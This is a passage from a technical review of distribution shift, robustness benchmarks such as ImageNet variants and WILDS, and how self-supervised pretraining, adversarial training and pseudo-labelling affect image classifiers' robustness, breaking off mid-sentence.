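# Data-Efficient Learning and Self-Supervised Pretraining as Routes to Robust Machine Learning Models

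## Shifted data, robustness and learning with few labels

In supervised training, the conventional method, people label each example ("tumour", "no tumour") and an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels. Developers then test the model on held-out examples from the same source. A good score is evidence that the model will do well on more data from that source, but only weak evidence that it will do well on other data. Accuracy often falls under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it learned from. One proposed remedy is to let the model first learn general features from large amounts of unlabelled data, then train it with a small number of human labels.

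Tumour detection shows how much accuracy can fall when data come from a new source. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, trained a standard neural network to decide whether a small patch of lymph node tissue contained breast cancer. The network correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from the hospitals that supplied the training data, but 70.3% of patches from a new hospital. Guessing would score 50%. Hospitals differ in how they stain and scan slides, and earlier work on similar data suggests that staining is the main source of variation. Researchers call accuracy on the familiar source in-distribution (ID) accuracy and accuracy on the new source out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

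### Kinds of shift

Shifts come in several kinds, and real cases often mix them. Corruption, the easiest to produce deliberately, adds noise, blur, fog or heavy compression to an image without changing what it shows. A new domain is a new source of data, such as another hospital or, in ecology, another camera trap (a motion-triggered camera left in the wild). Each camera trap has its own angle, light, vegetation and mix of animals.

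Some shifts change only how often familiar subgroups appear. In a satellite-image dataset with far fewer pictures from Africa than from the Americas, Koh and colleagues measured a model's accuracy at 55.3% on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa. Using the model mainly in Africa would lower its overall accuracy, even though its training data included African images.

Finally, a model may rely on a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, note that people photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land. A classifier can therefore score well by using the background, but will then misclassify a sea turtle on a beach. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*,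 call this kind of shift, which needs no unfamiliar inputs, "in-support". An "out-of-support" shift introduces something new, such as night-time photos after training on daytime ones.

### The test sets

Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and from test sets that keep its categories but change the pictures. ImageNet-V2 changes them least. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) gathered its 10,000 new images by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could, with the same photo-sharing site, similar upload dates and the same instructions to crowd workers. Accuracy was still 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set. Selecting only the easiest images restored the old scores almost exactly, which suggests that the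 new pictures are slightly harder.

The images in ImageNet-R differ much more from ImageNet's photos. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) collected 30,000 paintings, toys, cartoons, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, had an error rate of 7.9% on ordinary photos of those categories and 63.9% on the renditions. Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch, which contains 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

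Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples* by downloading photos from public websites, discarding every one that ResNet-50 classified correctly, and keeping 7,500 clear pictures from the rest. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, classifies about 2% of them correctly, while people get about 90%. Very low scores on ImageNet-A are partly a result of this filtering. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that once a model was better than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet brought at least eight on ImageNet-A.

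*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C as a standard test of robustness to artificial corruption. According to *RobustART* (2021), ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions (types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage) to ImageNet's validation images, each at five strengths.

ObjectNet, by Barbu and colleagues, consists of 50,000 photos that crowd workers took of everyday objects against varied backgrounds and from odd angles. Of its 313 categories, 113 overlap with ImageNet. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports a performance drop of about 40 to 45 points relative to ImageNet. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) recovered about 10–15% of the loss by cropping each picture to the object, but models still did badly, and many of the pictures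 were hard for people too.

Three further test sets come from the WILDS benchmark, whose ten datasets reflect shifts found in real applications. Camelyon17 is the tumour task above, with tissue from five hospitals. iWildCam has about 203,000 camera-trap photos with 182 species labels, and its test photos come from cameras not used in training. Performance is usually measured by macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally, and Koh and colleagues found that it fell from 47.0 to 31.0 on new cameras. In FMoW, the task is to classify satellite images into 62 land-use categories. Training images date from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards, and the score is accuracy on the worst of five world regions.

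A model can score lower on a shifted test set simply because the new data is harder. To check for this on FMoW, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included images from the test period. It reached 48.6% on the worst region, against 32.3% for the model trained only on older images, so most of the loss comes from the shift. These datasets are still in regular use, and *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) tests on all three.

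### Measuring robustness

Ranking models by OOD accuracy alone is misleading, as an example from Taori and colleagues shows. Suppose model A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B is one point more accurate on shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two tests, compared with 5 for model A. Model B's lead may come entirely from being a better classifier in general, rather than from any particular resistance to the shift.

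A fair comparison is possible because a model's ID accuracy often predicts its accuracy on shifted data. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models, and among the 78 with no special robustness training, ID accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly, along a straight line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding to more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern deep networks. The line explained 99.7% of the variation between models on a reproduction of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten categories, and 98.4% on FMoW. Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it.

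The line is straight only after a rescaling that stretches the ends of the accuracy scale, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. With the logit function as the rescaling, the expected OOD accuracy of an ordinary model with ID accuracy x is

β(x) = σ(w · logit(x) + b), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the inverse of the logit, and researchers fit the slope w and the offset b to a set of ordinary models, separately for each shift. A model's effective robustness is its OOD accuracy minus β(x).

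For example, if w = 1 and b = −1, the line predicts about 59.5% accuracy on the shifted data for a model with 80% ID accuracy, since logit(0.8) − 1 = 1.386 − 1 = 0.386 and σ(0.386) ≈ 0.595. A model with 80% ID accuracy that scores 65% on the shifted data has an effective robustness of about +5.5 points. Model A would be 15.5 points above its prediction on the same line. For model B, with 90% ID accuracy, the line predicts 76.8%, so its 76% is slightly below the prediction.

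Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why such a line might exist. Let two classes form two round clouds of points in a space of many dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and spread s. A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length one then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / s), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Now let the shift scale the centre by α, scale the spread by γ, and push the centre a distance c in a random direction Δ. The accuracy becomes

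Φ( (α/γ) · (θ·μ / s) + c · (θ·Δ) / (γs) ).

In high dimensions, a random direction Δ is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen without knowledge of Δ, so the second term is close to zero. The remaining term is the old quantity multiplied by α/γ, a factor that is the same for every classifier, so the classifiers fall close to a straight line on the rescaled axes. A classifier can depart from this line if its θ reflects some information about Δ, which pretraining data from elsewhere could in principle supply.

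The linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy has exceptions. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% on data from the new hospital. Without a linear trend to compare against, effective robustness means little on that dataset, and raw OOD scores over repeated training runs are more informative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant "nuisance" features can even reverse the relation, so that models with better ID accuracy do worse under the shift.

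Effective robustness can also increase when an intervention lowers both accuracies but lowers ID accuracy more. Relative robustness detects this because it is the OOD accuracy of a model with the intervention minus the OOD accuracy of the same model without it. On a test built from neighbouring video frames, Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a classifier) had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. Their relative robustness, measured on ResNet-50 models, averaged −8.5 points, which means they were less accurate on the shifted data than models trained without the intervention. A useful method needs both effective and relative robustness to be positive.

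Average accuracy hides failures on small groups, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. One WILDS task is to detect toxic online comments, and each group consists of comments that mention a particular demographic identity, such as Muslim or female. A standard model had 92.2% average accuracy on this task but only 56.0% worst-group accuracy. Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss, raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%.

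### Pretraining without labels

Self-supervised pretraining replaces human labels with a task built from the data. Contrastive methods train a network to recognise that two altered copies of one image belong together and that copies of different images do not. In self-distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network, whose weights are usually a slowly moving average of the student's earlier weights. DINO gives the student both small and large crops of an image but gives the teacher only the large ones, so the student has to infer the whole from a part. DINOv3 is a recent and much larger descendant. Masked prediction hides part of the input, such as words in a sentence or patches of a picture, and trains the network to fill the gap. Most large language models learn by next-token prediction, in which the network predicts the next word or word fragment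 from everything before it.

SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) present in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, is the clearest case to work through. For each image in a batch of N, the algorithm makes two views by random cropping, random colour changes and blurring. A large network, the backbone, turns each view into a list of features, and a small extra network, which the researchers discard after training, maps the features to a vector z. For a view i and its partner j the loss is

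ℓ(i, j) = −ln [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j) / τ) / Σ_(k≠i) exp(sim(z_i, z_k) / τ) ].

The similarity sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and ranges from −1 to 1. The sum runs over all 2N − 1 other views in the batch. The temperature τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

Suppose the batch holds one photo of a dog and one of a car, which makes four views. Let the first dog view have similarity 0.8 to the second dog view, and 0.2 and 0 to the two car views, with τ = 0.5. The three exponentials are 4.95, 1.49 and 1.00, which sum to 7.44. The second dog view accounts for 66.5% of that total, so the loss is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41. If all three similarities were equal, the loss would be ln 3, about 1.10. If a car view had the 0.8 and the second dog view had the 0.2, the loss would be 1.61. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss across all views in every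 batch. With 4,096 images in a batch, the network must distinguish each view from 8,190 others. Some of these may also show dogs, because the algorithm has no labels and treats every other image as different.

The choice of alterations affects how good the learned features are. Chen and colleagues found that with cropping alone, the network solved the matching task almost perfectly but learned poor features. They suspect that it was comparing colours, since two crops of one photo usually share a colour distribution. Strong random colour changes prevent this comparison. In their tests, going from the weakest to the strongest colour distortion, with blur added, raised accuracy on SimCLR features from 59.6% to 64.5% but lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.4%. SimCLR is still a common reference point. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised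 Objectives* (2025) uses it as the main example and derives a closely related loss from a supervised objective.

### From pretrained model to task

To make a classifier from a pretrained backbone, a developer adds a head, a small final layer that turns features into a prediction. A linear probe trains only the head on the labelled examples and keeps the backbone frozen, while full fine-tuning trains the whole network. Some models can also be used zero-shot, meaning without any task labels. CLIP, for example, learned from about 400 million pairs of images and captions and can sort pictures into categories that the user describes in words. Few-shot learning uses a handful of labelled examples, and low-shot learning uses a small fraction of the normal labelled set. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, for instance, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues train with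 1, 5 or about 13 images per ImageNet category.

Learning with few labels can still require a lot of data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a SimCLR model on 1% of ImageNet's labels, about 13 per category, and the right answer was among the model's top five guesses for 85.8% of test images. This beat AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network trained on a hundred times as many labels. But the SimCLR backbone had already been trained on the full set of more than a million images without their labels. The method reduces human annotation, which helps most where labels need an expert, such as a pathologist, but it requires more raw data and computing. Someone with only 13,000 images in total, and no pretrained model to download, could not repeat the result.

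### Why pretraining might help

Researchers usually give two reasons for expecting self-supervised pretraining to improve robustness. The first is the training objective. Training on labels rewards any feature that separates the categories, so once the sea is enough to identify a turtle, nothing pushes the network to represent the shell. Telling each image apart from thousands of others, or reconstructing its missing parts, requires the network to represent much more of the image. If the sea then stops being a reliable cue, the head can still use the shell. This argument is plausible but not conclusive. The colour shortcut shows that networks can also solve unlabelled tasks using superficial features, and the head may still rely on the sea even if the backbone represents both.

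The other reason is coverage. A broad pretraining set contains lighting, viewpoints and styles that a task's own labelled set lacks, so the backbone may have already trained on images similar to a shifted input. Of the methods that Taori and colleagues tested, only training on larger and more diverse data helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small and uneven. A network trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of +1.5 points, whereas another, trained on 300 million images from a Google collection, had −0.23. Those images carried labels or hashtags, so the result is evidence about coverage, not about learning without labels. Isolating the effect of the objective requires training a supervised and a self-supervised model on the same images.

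Miller and colleagues found a similar unevenness when they fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. These networks scored higher than networks trained from scratch, both ID and OOD. On FMoW, they stayed on the same line relating ID to OOD accuracy as the other networks, so their OOD gain was no more than their better ID accuracy predicted. On iWildCam, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that the two datasets differ because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which helps with an unfamiliar camera trap, whereas satellite images are always taken from straight above.

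## First experiments: corrupted images, wrong labels and adversarial attacks

The claim that pretraining makes models more robust took shape in 2019, after researchers had begun to doubt that pretraining was useful. In 2018, Kaiming He and colleagues reported that an object-detection network trained from scratch for long enough matched one pretrained on ImageNet. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) agreed that pretraining may not improve ordinary accuracy but argued that it helps under harder conditions. A few months later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) made a similar argument for self-supervision in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. Both groups worked mainly with CIFAR-10 and its 100-category counterpart, CIFAR-100, each of which has 50,000 labelled training images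 of 32 by 32 pixels.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly, although a person would still answer correctly. Such inputs exist for speech recognition and malware detection as well as for images. In the usual image test, the attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by at most ε. For CIFAR-10, the standard ε is 8/255, or 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, a change that people barely notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under attack.

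The corruptions in ImageNet-C are the same for every model, whereas an attacker tailors each change to the model under attack. The most common method, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point close to the original image. It calculates how changing each colour value would affect the model's loss, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has moved past the allowed distance from the original. Ten or more repetitions are usually enough. In the pretraining paper's tests, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 96.0% on unaltered ("clean") images and 0.0% under a 20-step attack.

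Adversarial training runs this attack during training. It looks for model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ within ε of x of loss(θ, x′, y) ],

where x is a training image and y its label. The inner step finds the most damaging permitted version of each image, and the outer step adjusts the model to classify that version correctly. This takes at least ten times as long as normal training and lowers accuracy on clean images. It was nevertheless the one defence that had held up by 2019, since stronger attacks had broken nearly all the others. Because weak attacks flatter a model, the public leaderboard RobustBench re-scores published models with AutoAttack, a bundle of four attack methods.

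### Pretraining on ImageNet's labels

Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained their networks on ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR's size, then fine-tuned every layer on CIFAR. The pretraining used ImageNet's human labels, so these experiments tested the value of extra labelled data from another dataset.

For the attack test, both pretraining and fine-tuning used adversarial training, with only five passes over the CIFAR images in fine-tuning. The baseline was adversarial training on CIFAR alone. Pretraining raised robust accuracy from 45.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.3% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The gain persists under RobustBench's stricter testing, where the pretrained model scores 54.92% and the standard adversarially trained network of the time scores 44.04%.

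Removing the 153 ImageNet categories that resemble CIFAR-10's reduced the benefit by only about one point, so it did not depend on pretraining with the same kinds of object. Robustness also carried over when the researchers froze the backbone and adversarially trained only the last layer on CIFAR-10. That model reached 46.6%, slightly more than the baseline. But pretraining without attacks, or against attacks designed to produce one particular wrong answer, gave no substantial robustness.

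Pretraining without attacks did help with wrong labels. The researchers replaced a share of the training labels with random ones, using eleven shares from 0 to 100%, and averaged the error on correctly labelled test images. Pretraining cut this average from 28.7% to 15.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.4% to 39.1% on CIFAR-100. Without pretraining, forward correction, a method designed for noisy labels, lowered it only to 25.5% and 52.6%. Networks trained for a long time on noisy labels memorise the mistakes, and a pretrained network needs fewer passes over the data, in this case 10 instead of 100.

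They also tested whether a classifier can recognise unfamiliar inputs, such as textures or street scenes shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10, by treating a low top probability as a sign of unfamiliarity. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a lower top probability than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. Pretraining raised it from 91.5% to 94.5% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and from 69.4% to 83.1% with CIFAR-100, but only from 71.8% to 73.9% with Tiny ImageNet, a set of somewhat larger photos.

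The paper has no test on corrupted images. Its other experiments covered calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and training sets in which some classes are rare. On the most imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, pretraining cut the error from 23.7% to 8.0%. Much of that gain probably comes from having more data, because the baseline had only a few hundred images for its rarest classes.

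### Rotation prediction as an extra task

The second paper needed no outside images. Hendrycks and colleagues turned each training image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and had a second head on the same network predict the angle. The total loss was

loss = (error on the label) + 0.5 × (average error on the four rotations).

The rotation term needs no human labels, but the first term uses them for every training image, so self-supervision supplemented supervised training. Predicting rotation was expected to help because telling whether a zebra is upside down requires some grasp of its shape, whereas its stripes alone may be enough to name it.

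Adding the extra task to adversarial training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.8% to 50.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.2% to 83.5%. Adding it to TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training, raised robust accuracy by only 1.22 points.

For corruption, they compared ordinary training with and without the rotation task on CIFAR-10-C, a counterpart of ImageNet-C with 19 kinds of corruption. Average accuracy rose from 72.3% to 76.9%. Accuracy rose by more than 11 points each on Gaussian noise and glass blur, but fell slightly on heavy JPEG compression. Clean accuracy also rose, from 94.7% to 95.5%. On a logit line with a slope of 1, that gain alone would predict 75.6% on the corrupted images, which leaves only 1.3 of the 4.6 points as effective robustness. The true slope for this test could be different, and they did not fit such a line.

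In the noisy-label experiments, the network trained first on rotations alone and then on both losses together. Average error fell from 27.4% to 21.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.6% to 47.4% on CIFAR-100. These gains are less than half those from ImageNet pretraining, but ImageNet pretraining uses more than a million additional labelled images. When every label was correct, the rotation models did worse than the baseline, by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100.

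The rotation task raised the score for detecting unfamiliar images from 91.4% to 96.2%. In a harder test, the only kind in the paper that used no class labels, the network trained on images from a single CIFAR-10 class and had to flag images from the other nine. Predicting rotations and small horizontal or vertical shifts gave an average score of 90.1%, compared with 87.3% for a supervised detector that had also trained on a large collection of other images. On 30 ImageNet classes, the scores were 85.7% and 56.1%. Better detection lets an operator set unfamiliar images aside, but it does not help the model classify them.

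### Self-supervised pretraining and wrong labels

In the rotation experiments, the network continued to train on the extra task while learning from the labels, so the effect of pretraining alone was unclear. *Pre-Train To Gain* (Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth, 2025) isolated this effect by pretraining a network with SimCLR, the contrastive method, on the CIFAR-10 training images without labels, then training it on the noisy labels in the ordinary way for 10 passes. For comparison, the same 10 passes were run from random weights and from ImageNet weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent on correctly labelled test images, averaged over five runs.

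| Share of wrong labels | Random start | ImageNet start | SimCLR start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| 40% | 73.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| 60% | 59.5 | 74.0 | 77.5 |
| 80% | 27.3 | 33.7 | 57.2 |

At low noise the two pretrained starting points performed similarly, with ImageNet slightly ahead. At 80% noise SimCLR was 23 points better, although the ImageNet results varied a lot between runs. This is probably because SimCLR had already grouped the CIFAR-10 images roughly by class before the network saw any labels. The ImageNet features showed no such grouping, and the network depended more on the noisy labels to create it.

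The random-start baseline is weak. It reached only 83.3% with correct labels, whereas ordinary training of a different network reached 94.7% in the rotation experiments, so some of the advantage at low noise probably comes from the extra training time. Szczecina and colleagues partly addressed this by extending the supervised stage to 100 passes on CIFAR-100 with 60% wrong labels. The SimCLR network stayed ahead and memorised the errors more slowly. It also did better with mistakes made by real annotators, raising accuracy from 72.7% to 78.7% on a version of CIFAR-10 with about 40% wrong labels.

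SimCLR pretraining needs enough images to learn from. On an image segmentation task with about 1,500 training images, starting from ImageNet-pretrained weights clearly beat SimCLR pretraining on the task's own images. Starting from the ImageNet weights and then running SimCLR gave the best result.

### Why resisting attacks takes more data

Adversarial training is limited by its supply of training examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) observed that an adversarially trained network classified nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%. The resistance to attack that it learned on the training images did not fully carry over to new ones.

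Schmidt and colleagues explained the gap with a model of two clouds centred at μ and −μ, like the one Miller and colleagues later used for the line between ID and OOD accuracy. Each example has d measurements, each entry of μ is about 1 in size, and the spread s is a small constant times d^(1/4). For large d, the noise in any single measurement is much larger than the difference between the classes, but all d measurements together separate them well. The weight vector θ of their linear classifier is the average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). They proved that a single training example is enough for an error of at most 1%.

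An attacker who may shift every measurement by ε will shift each one against the sign of its weight. This lowers the classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. After n examples, each weight is its true value of about 1 in size plus noise of about s/√n. While that noise dominates, the absolute weights sum to roughly d·s/√n, so the attacker can remove about ε·d·s/√n from the score. The average score of a correct example is about d. The attack therefore succeeds until n exceeds roughly

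ε² · s², which is proportional to ε² · √d.

The classifier needs one example for ordinary accuracy, but the number it needs for robust accuracy grows with √d, where d is the input dimension. Going from images of 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 multiplies √d by seven.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid this. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, any classifier gets close to half of its answers wrong under attack, about the same as always giving the same answer. When examples are scarce, even the best estimate of μ is small in every measurement, so the attacker can shift both clouds, as the learner estimates them, onto the same spot.

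Real photographs are not distributed as two round clouds, and the gap depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every measurement is either +1 or −1, rounding each input to the nearer value undoes any attack with ε below 1, so a single example is again enough. A similar rounding step improved robustness on MNIST, a set of almost purely black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

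### Unlabelled images with guessed labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the extra examples need not have labels. Robustness mostly requires a model to give the same answer for an image and slightly altered versions of it, which can be checked without knowing the right answer. They proved that in the two-cloud model, the number of labels needed for ordinary accuracy is also enough for robust accuracy if the learner has enough unlabelled examples.

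Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, without attacks, on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images.
2. Use this classifier to guess a label for each of 500,000 unlabelled images. Such guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network on all 550,000 images with a loss that penalises both wrong answers and unstable ones.

The loss in the third step is

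−log p(y | x) + β · max over x′ within ε of x of KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x′) ),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for image x. KL measures how far the network's predictions for x′ differ from those for x, and β sets how much weight stability gets. Only the first term uses the label, which may be a guess.

The unlabelled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most of its pictures show things outside CIFAR-10's ten categories, so the researchers trained another classifier to pick out 50,000 likely images per category. They excluded pictures close to the test set.

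Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES, which uses the same kind of loss on labelled images only. Under the stricter attack used by RobustBench, the figures are 59.53% and 53.08%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. When Carmon and colleagues used the same 500,000 images for ordinary self-training, without the stability term, the network scored 96.4% on clean images and 0% under attack.

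The number of labels mattered surprisingly little. Robust self-training with pseudo-labels from a classifier trained on only 8,000 labelled images still beat the baseline trained on all 50,000. For photos of house numbers, the extra 531,000 images had real labels, so the researchers could measure how much accuracy the pseudo-labels lost. Under attacks at half the usual limit, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with real labels.

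These results depend on unlabelled images that closely resemble the test images. Mixing in random pictures reduced the gain, though it was still noticeable when only half of the images were relevant. Additional images also helped less as their number grew, and the first 100,000 provided about half of the total benefit. Researchers also use self-training on unlabelled data from a new domain to deal with natural shifts, but the first classifier's guessed labels are less reliable there because it has no labelled examples from that domain.

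### Later records and their cost

Later work replaced collected images with generated ones. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce additional training images. It reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any outside dataset, beating earlier results that had used one. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also trained the classifier to align its internal features with the diffusion model's, which consistently improved adversarial training.

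The highest scores on RobustBench come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). It modifies adversarially trained networks by replacing feature values close to their average with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker can exploit. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%, and on ImageNet, where the standard limit is 4/255, from 59.56% to 62.12%. Both were still the best results when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard in July 2026. The record CIFAR-10 model scores 93.6% on clean images, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier, and the ImageNet model scores 78.8%, 12.2 points below.

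More data and larger networks may not fully close the remaining gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) trained networks of various sizes on large sets of generated images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that this study found robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. This is partly because some attacks within the permitted limit change an image so much that people misread it too.

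### Pretrained encoders without adversarial training

All of these records rely on adversarial training. The evidence so far suggests that a large pretrained image encoder could not resist attacks without it. Ordinary supervised training and self-training both gave 0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and ImageNet pretraining without attacks added no substantial robustness. Those networks were fairly small, but the usual self-supervised objectives also give no direct protection, since contrastive learning trains a network to ignore random crops and colour changes, not the worst change an attacker can find.

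Zimmerli and colleagues did test current encoders, but with a different kind of attack. They compared 36 image models on visible changes such as coloured geometric masks, pasted objects, the ImageNet-C corruptions and the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R. The attacker had no access to the models' internals. DINOv2, a self-supervised family, did best, and its largest version misclassified 10.3% of the images that it had classified correctly before the change. The average was 28.4% for self-supervised models and 34.3% for supervised ones. These groups also differ in size and training data, and the researchers concluded that the training method mattered little compared with model size and careful data selection. DINOv2's good result is not evidence that it would resist small worst-case changes, because the test did not include them.

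Extra data and self-supervision have improved adversarial robustness considerably, by roughly 5 to 12 points in the 2019 experiments, but only in combination with adversarial training. These experiments don't show whether either one helps with natural shifts, because the test images, apart from deliberate alterations, came from the same source as the training images and not from a new hospital, camera or region. Robustness to attack is also a poor guide to robustness to natural shifts, since the adversarially trained models that Taori and colleagues tested on video frames were less accurate than ordinary ones. Even robustness to one artificial change may not extend to another. When Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned networks on images covered with geometric masks, the networks learned to cope with new mask shapes but not with new mask colours.

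## Self-supervised and supervised models trained on the same data

Comparisons between self-supervised and supervised models often change both the training objective and the amount of data. For example, *Scaling Channel-Adaptive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), which studies microscopy images of cells, reports that self-supervised features are substantially more robust to new domains. But the self-supervised models were pretrained on an extended collection of images, while the supervised baseline could learn only from the annotated part, so either difference could explain the advantage.

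Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, avoided this problem by training every model on the same images. Every model also got the same random alterations, such as crops, flips and blur, because these can change what a network learns. The researchers compared eight methods:

- ordinary supervised training
- three self-supervised methods: SimCLR, and two others, BYOL and SimSiam, which also match altered copies of an image but do not contrast them with other images
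- four kinds of auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from that list, also without labels

### Why labels might encourage shortcuts

The simplest test, MNIST-CIFAR, shows the reasoning behind the study. Each image joins a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photo. In the training images, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 always with a plane, so either half is enough to predict the label.

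The usual loss for a labelled image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The correction that training makes to the score for that label is proportional to 1 − p. Digits are much easier to tell apart than vehicles, so the network soon reaches a p of, say, 0.999 from the digit alone. The loss is then 0.001, and the correction is a thousandth of its maximum. Learning to recognise planes would barely reduce the loss, so training does little to make the network represent them.

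Shi and colleagues expected self-supervised networks and auto-encoders to keep features that supervised networks drop, because training without labels requires details from both halves of an image. An auto-encoder has to reconstruct the whole image, and a self-supervised network has to match the image with its altered copy among others that also show a 0 and a car.

Besides labels, the choice of activation function can contribute to this kind of shortcut. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found that supervised networks with the standard activation function (the simple non-linear step between layers) were prone to shortcuts on similar digit-and-photo collages. Replacing that function with learned ones could steer the same supervised training towards either half of the image.

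### Datasets with an adjustable shortcut

In the shifted version of MNIST-CIFAR, digits and photos are paired at random. The main task is to name the vehicle in the photo, and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

CdSprites contains computer-drawn ovals, hearts and squares, and the harder task is to name the shape. A number r sets how closely colour follows shape in the training images. At r = 1, every shape has its own colour, and at r = 0, the colours are random. The shifted images always have random colours, and random guessing gives 33.3% accuracy.

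Shi and colleagues also used two WILDS datasets, the tumour patches of Camelyon17 and the satellite images of FMoW. The shift in these datasets is realistic but hard to control, so they also made versions with a known spurious correlation by selecting the training images. At r = 1, all the healthy tissue in the Camelyon17 version comes from two hospitals and all the tumour tissue from a third, so a network can detect tumours by recognising the third hospital's slides. In the FMoW version, ports appear only in images from Asia, hospitals only in Europe and stadiums only in the Americas. For lower r, they mixed in other combinations and kept the total number of images the same. The ID test images had the same correlation as the training images, while the shifted test images were unchanged.

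### Three measures

A model can score poorly on shifted data because its backbone lacks a useful feature or because its head ignores it. To separate these causes, Shi and colleagues froze each backbone and trained two linear heads on it, one with the original training data and the other with a small labelled sample of the shifted data. For Camelyon17 and FMoW, this sample was 10% of the shifted test images, and they tested on the rest.

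Their first measure is OOD accuracy with the retrained head. The other two are

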